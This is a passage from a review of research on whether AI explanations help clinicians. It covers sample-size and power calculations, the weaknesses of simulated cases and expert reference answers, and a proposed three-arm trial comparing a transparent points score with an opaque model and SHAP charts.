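
The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of judgements.

Judgements by the same clinician are not independent, because a good diagnostician tends to get many cases right. If each clinician judges eight cases and results from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. That is about 1,853 judgements per group, which would take 232 clinicians per group and 464 in total. With 40 cases each, the study would still need about 134 clinicians per group, and adding more cases could not bring that below 109.

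A study needs fewer clinicians if each one uses both displays, because differences in skill then largely cancel out. With four cases per display, about 245 clinicians in total would be enough if the explanation affected everyone equally. But the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues suggests that the effect varies between clinicians. What clinicians learn from one display can also affect how they use the next, which is why Haag left such designs out of the meta-analysis.

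A more typical study, with 20 clinicians per group and eight cases each, has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 90% but would usually miss a rise to 80%. If the true rise is 5 points, the study can reach statistical significance only when chance inflates the observed rise to about 12 points. Significant effects found in small studies therefore tend to be overestimates, which is a reason for caution about Panigutti's finding from 28 health workers that explanations greatly increased reliance.

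The confidence interval around a null result shows which effect sizes the result rules out. The null result for the description of QCancer is informative because even the most favourable value in its interval is small. Jabbour's image-diagnosis experiment with 457 clinicians is partly informative. It rules out full protection from a biased model, but it doesn't rule out partial protection large enough to be useful.

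Null results from small studies, such as Wysocki's on trust, are much weaker evidence. Small samples also weaken comparisons between displays. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in the skin study performed best with the prediction alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

A null result can also be fairly precise but answer a narrower question. Laxar's is about random reasons, not accurate ones.

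Tests of error detection need especially large samples because only the cases with wrong advice count. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong predictions that clinicians reject, a study needs about 385 independent judgements of wrong predictions per group. If each clinician judges two, and judgements by the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, that means about 210 clinicians per group. Han's experiment with evidence cards had 28 participants per group, each of whom saw six wrong answers. Under the same assumption about correlation, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 18 points, so the observed gain of 5 points is compatible with a useful effect or none.

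### Invented patients and uncertain answers

The studies also have weaknesses that larger samples would not fix. Most of the experiments used written cases, in which a mistake harms nobody. Participants may check less carefully than they would for a real patient, or more carefully because they have time and know that researchers are watching. Only four of the 51 studies in the imaging review took place in real or nearly real care. In one, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw predictions with heat maps. In another, at three hospitals, diagnosis improved. The review found no studies that measured whether patients benefited, and none that followed clinicians over time.

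Experiments with simulated models have a different limitation. They can show how clinicians react to an explanation, but not whether real software would give that explanation when it made a mistake. *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data* (Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately describe the model's reasoning, from plausible ones, which make sense to the reader. An explanation written for an invented prediction can be plausible, but it can't be faithful, because there is no model reasoning to describe.

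Researchers also need reference answers to judge which decisions were right, and these often come from expert opinion. Jacobs used five experts, and the QCancer experiments used the model as the reference. Errors in the reference answers hide real improvements. Suppose clinicians' true accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, but the reference answer is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, independently of the clinicians' own mistakes. Measured accuracy then rises only from 70% to 74%. To detect this smaller difference, a study would need about 1,970 independent judgements per group instead of 1,090.

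If the experts and clinicians share a mistaken belief, a model that corrects it will seem to make clinicians less accurate, and an explanation that persuades them to accept the correction will look harmful.

Several studies, including Brown's and the test of AICare, had no group that saw the prediction without an explanation. These studies can help designers improve a display, but they can't show that the explanation increased trust or improved decisions.

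### Testing a transparent model against an opaque one

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a direct comparison, with clinicians, between a transparent model and an equally accurate opaque one. The apartment experiments used lay people, and the study in Pavia did not test a prediction shown on its own. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* comes closer by comparing transparent and opaque assistance for professional sleep scorers. However, the scorers identify brief awakenings in sleep recordings and do not estimate a patient's future risk. Haag also calls for comparisons of interpretable models with post-hoc methods.

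A suitable trial could use two models that predict deterioration on the ward, a short points score and a neural network. Both would be trained on the same records and have the same accuracy in new patients. The researchers would choose cases in which the two models gave almost the same risk, then randomly assign clinicians to three groups:

| Group | What clinicians would see |
|---|---|
| Bare prediction | The risk |
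| Transparent model | The risk and the complete points score |
| Opaque model with post-hoc explanation | The risk and a SHAP chart |

All participants would receive the same facts about accuracy and see the same risk for each patient. Any difference between the groups would then come from what else they saw. If the groups saw different risks, one might do better only because its model was more accurate for those patients.

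Each clinician would decide whether to call for intensive care, then see the prediction and decide again. Of 24 cases, 20 would have sound predictions and 4 would have deliberate faults that affected both models equally. These faults could include another patient's lactate result, a learned error like the one about asthma, and a serious illness that neither model considers. An independent panel would have to agree in advance on the right decision for each case.

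The main result would be how often clinicians kept a correct decision when the prediction was wrong. The researchers would also measure how often clinicians switched to a correct prediction, because otherwise a display that made them reject every prediction would look like a success. Ratings of trust would come last. With four faulty predictions per clinician, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the main result would take about 125 clinicians per group, or 375 in all. That is fewer than Jabbour recruited, although correcting for three comparisons would raise the number somewhat. The trial would be too small to show which kinds of fault each display helped clinicians catch.

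Another group could study the points score for ten minutes before the first case and then see only the predicted risk. This would test whether clinicians benefit more from studying the model beforehand than from seeing it while they decide.

This part of the question has to be tested in simulation because no hospital could ethically plant wrong predictions in real care. A ward trial could compare how often staff act on each model's warnings and what happens to their patients, but it could only use errors that occur naturally. If 1 prediction in 50 were wrong, each group in the trial would need about 25,000 predictions to produce the 500 wrong ones that 125 clinicians would see in the simulation.
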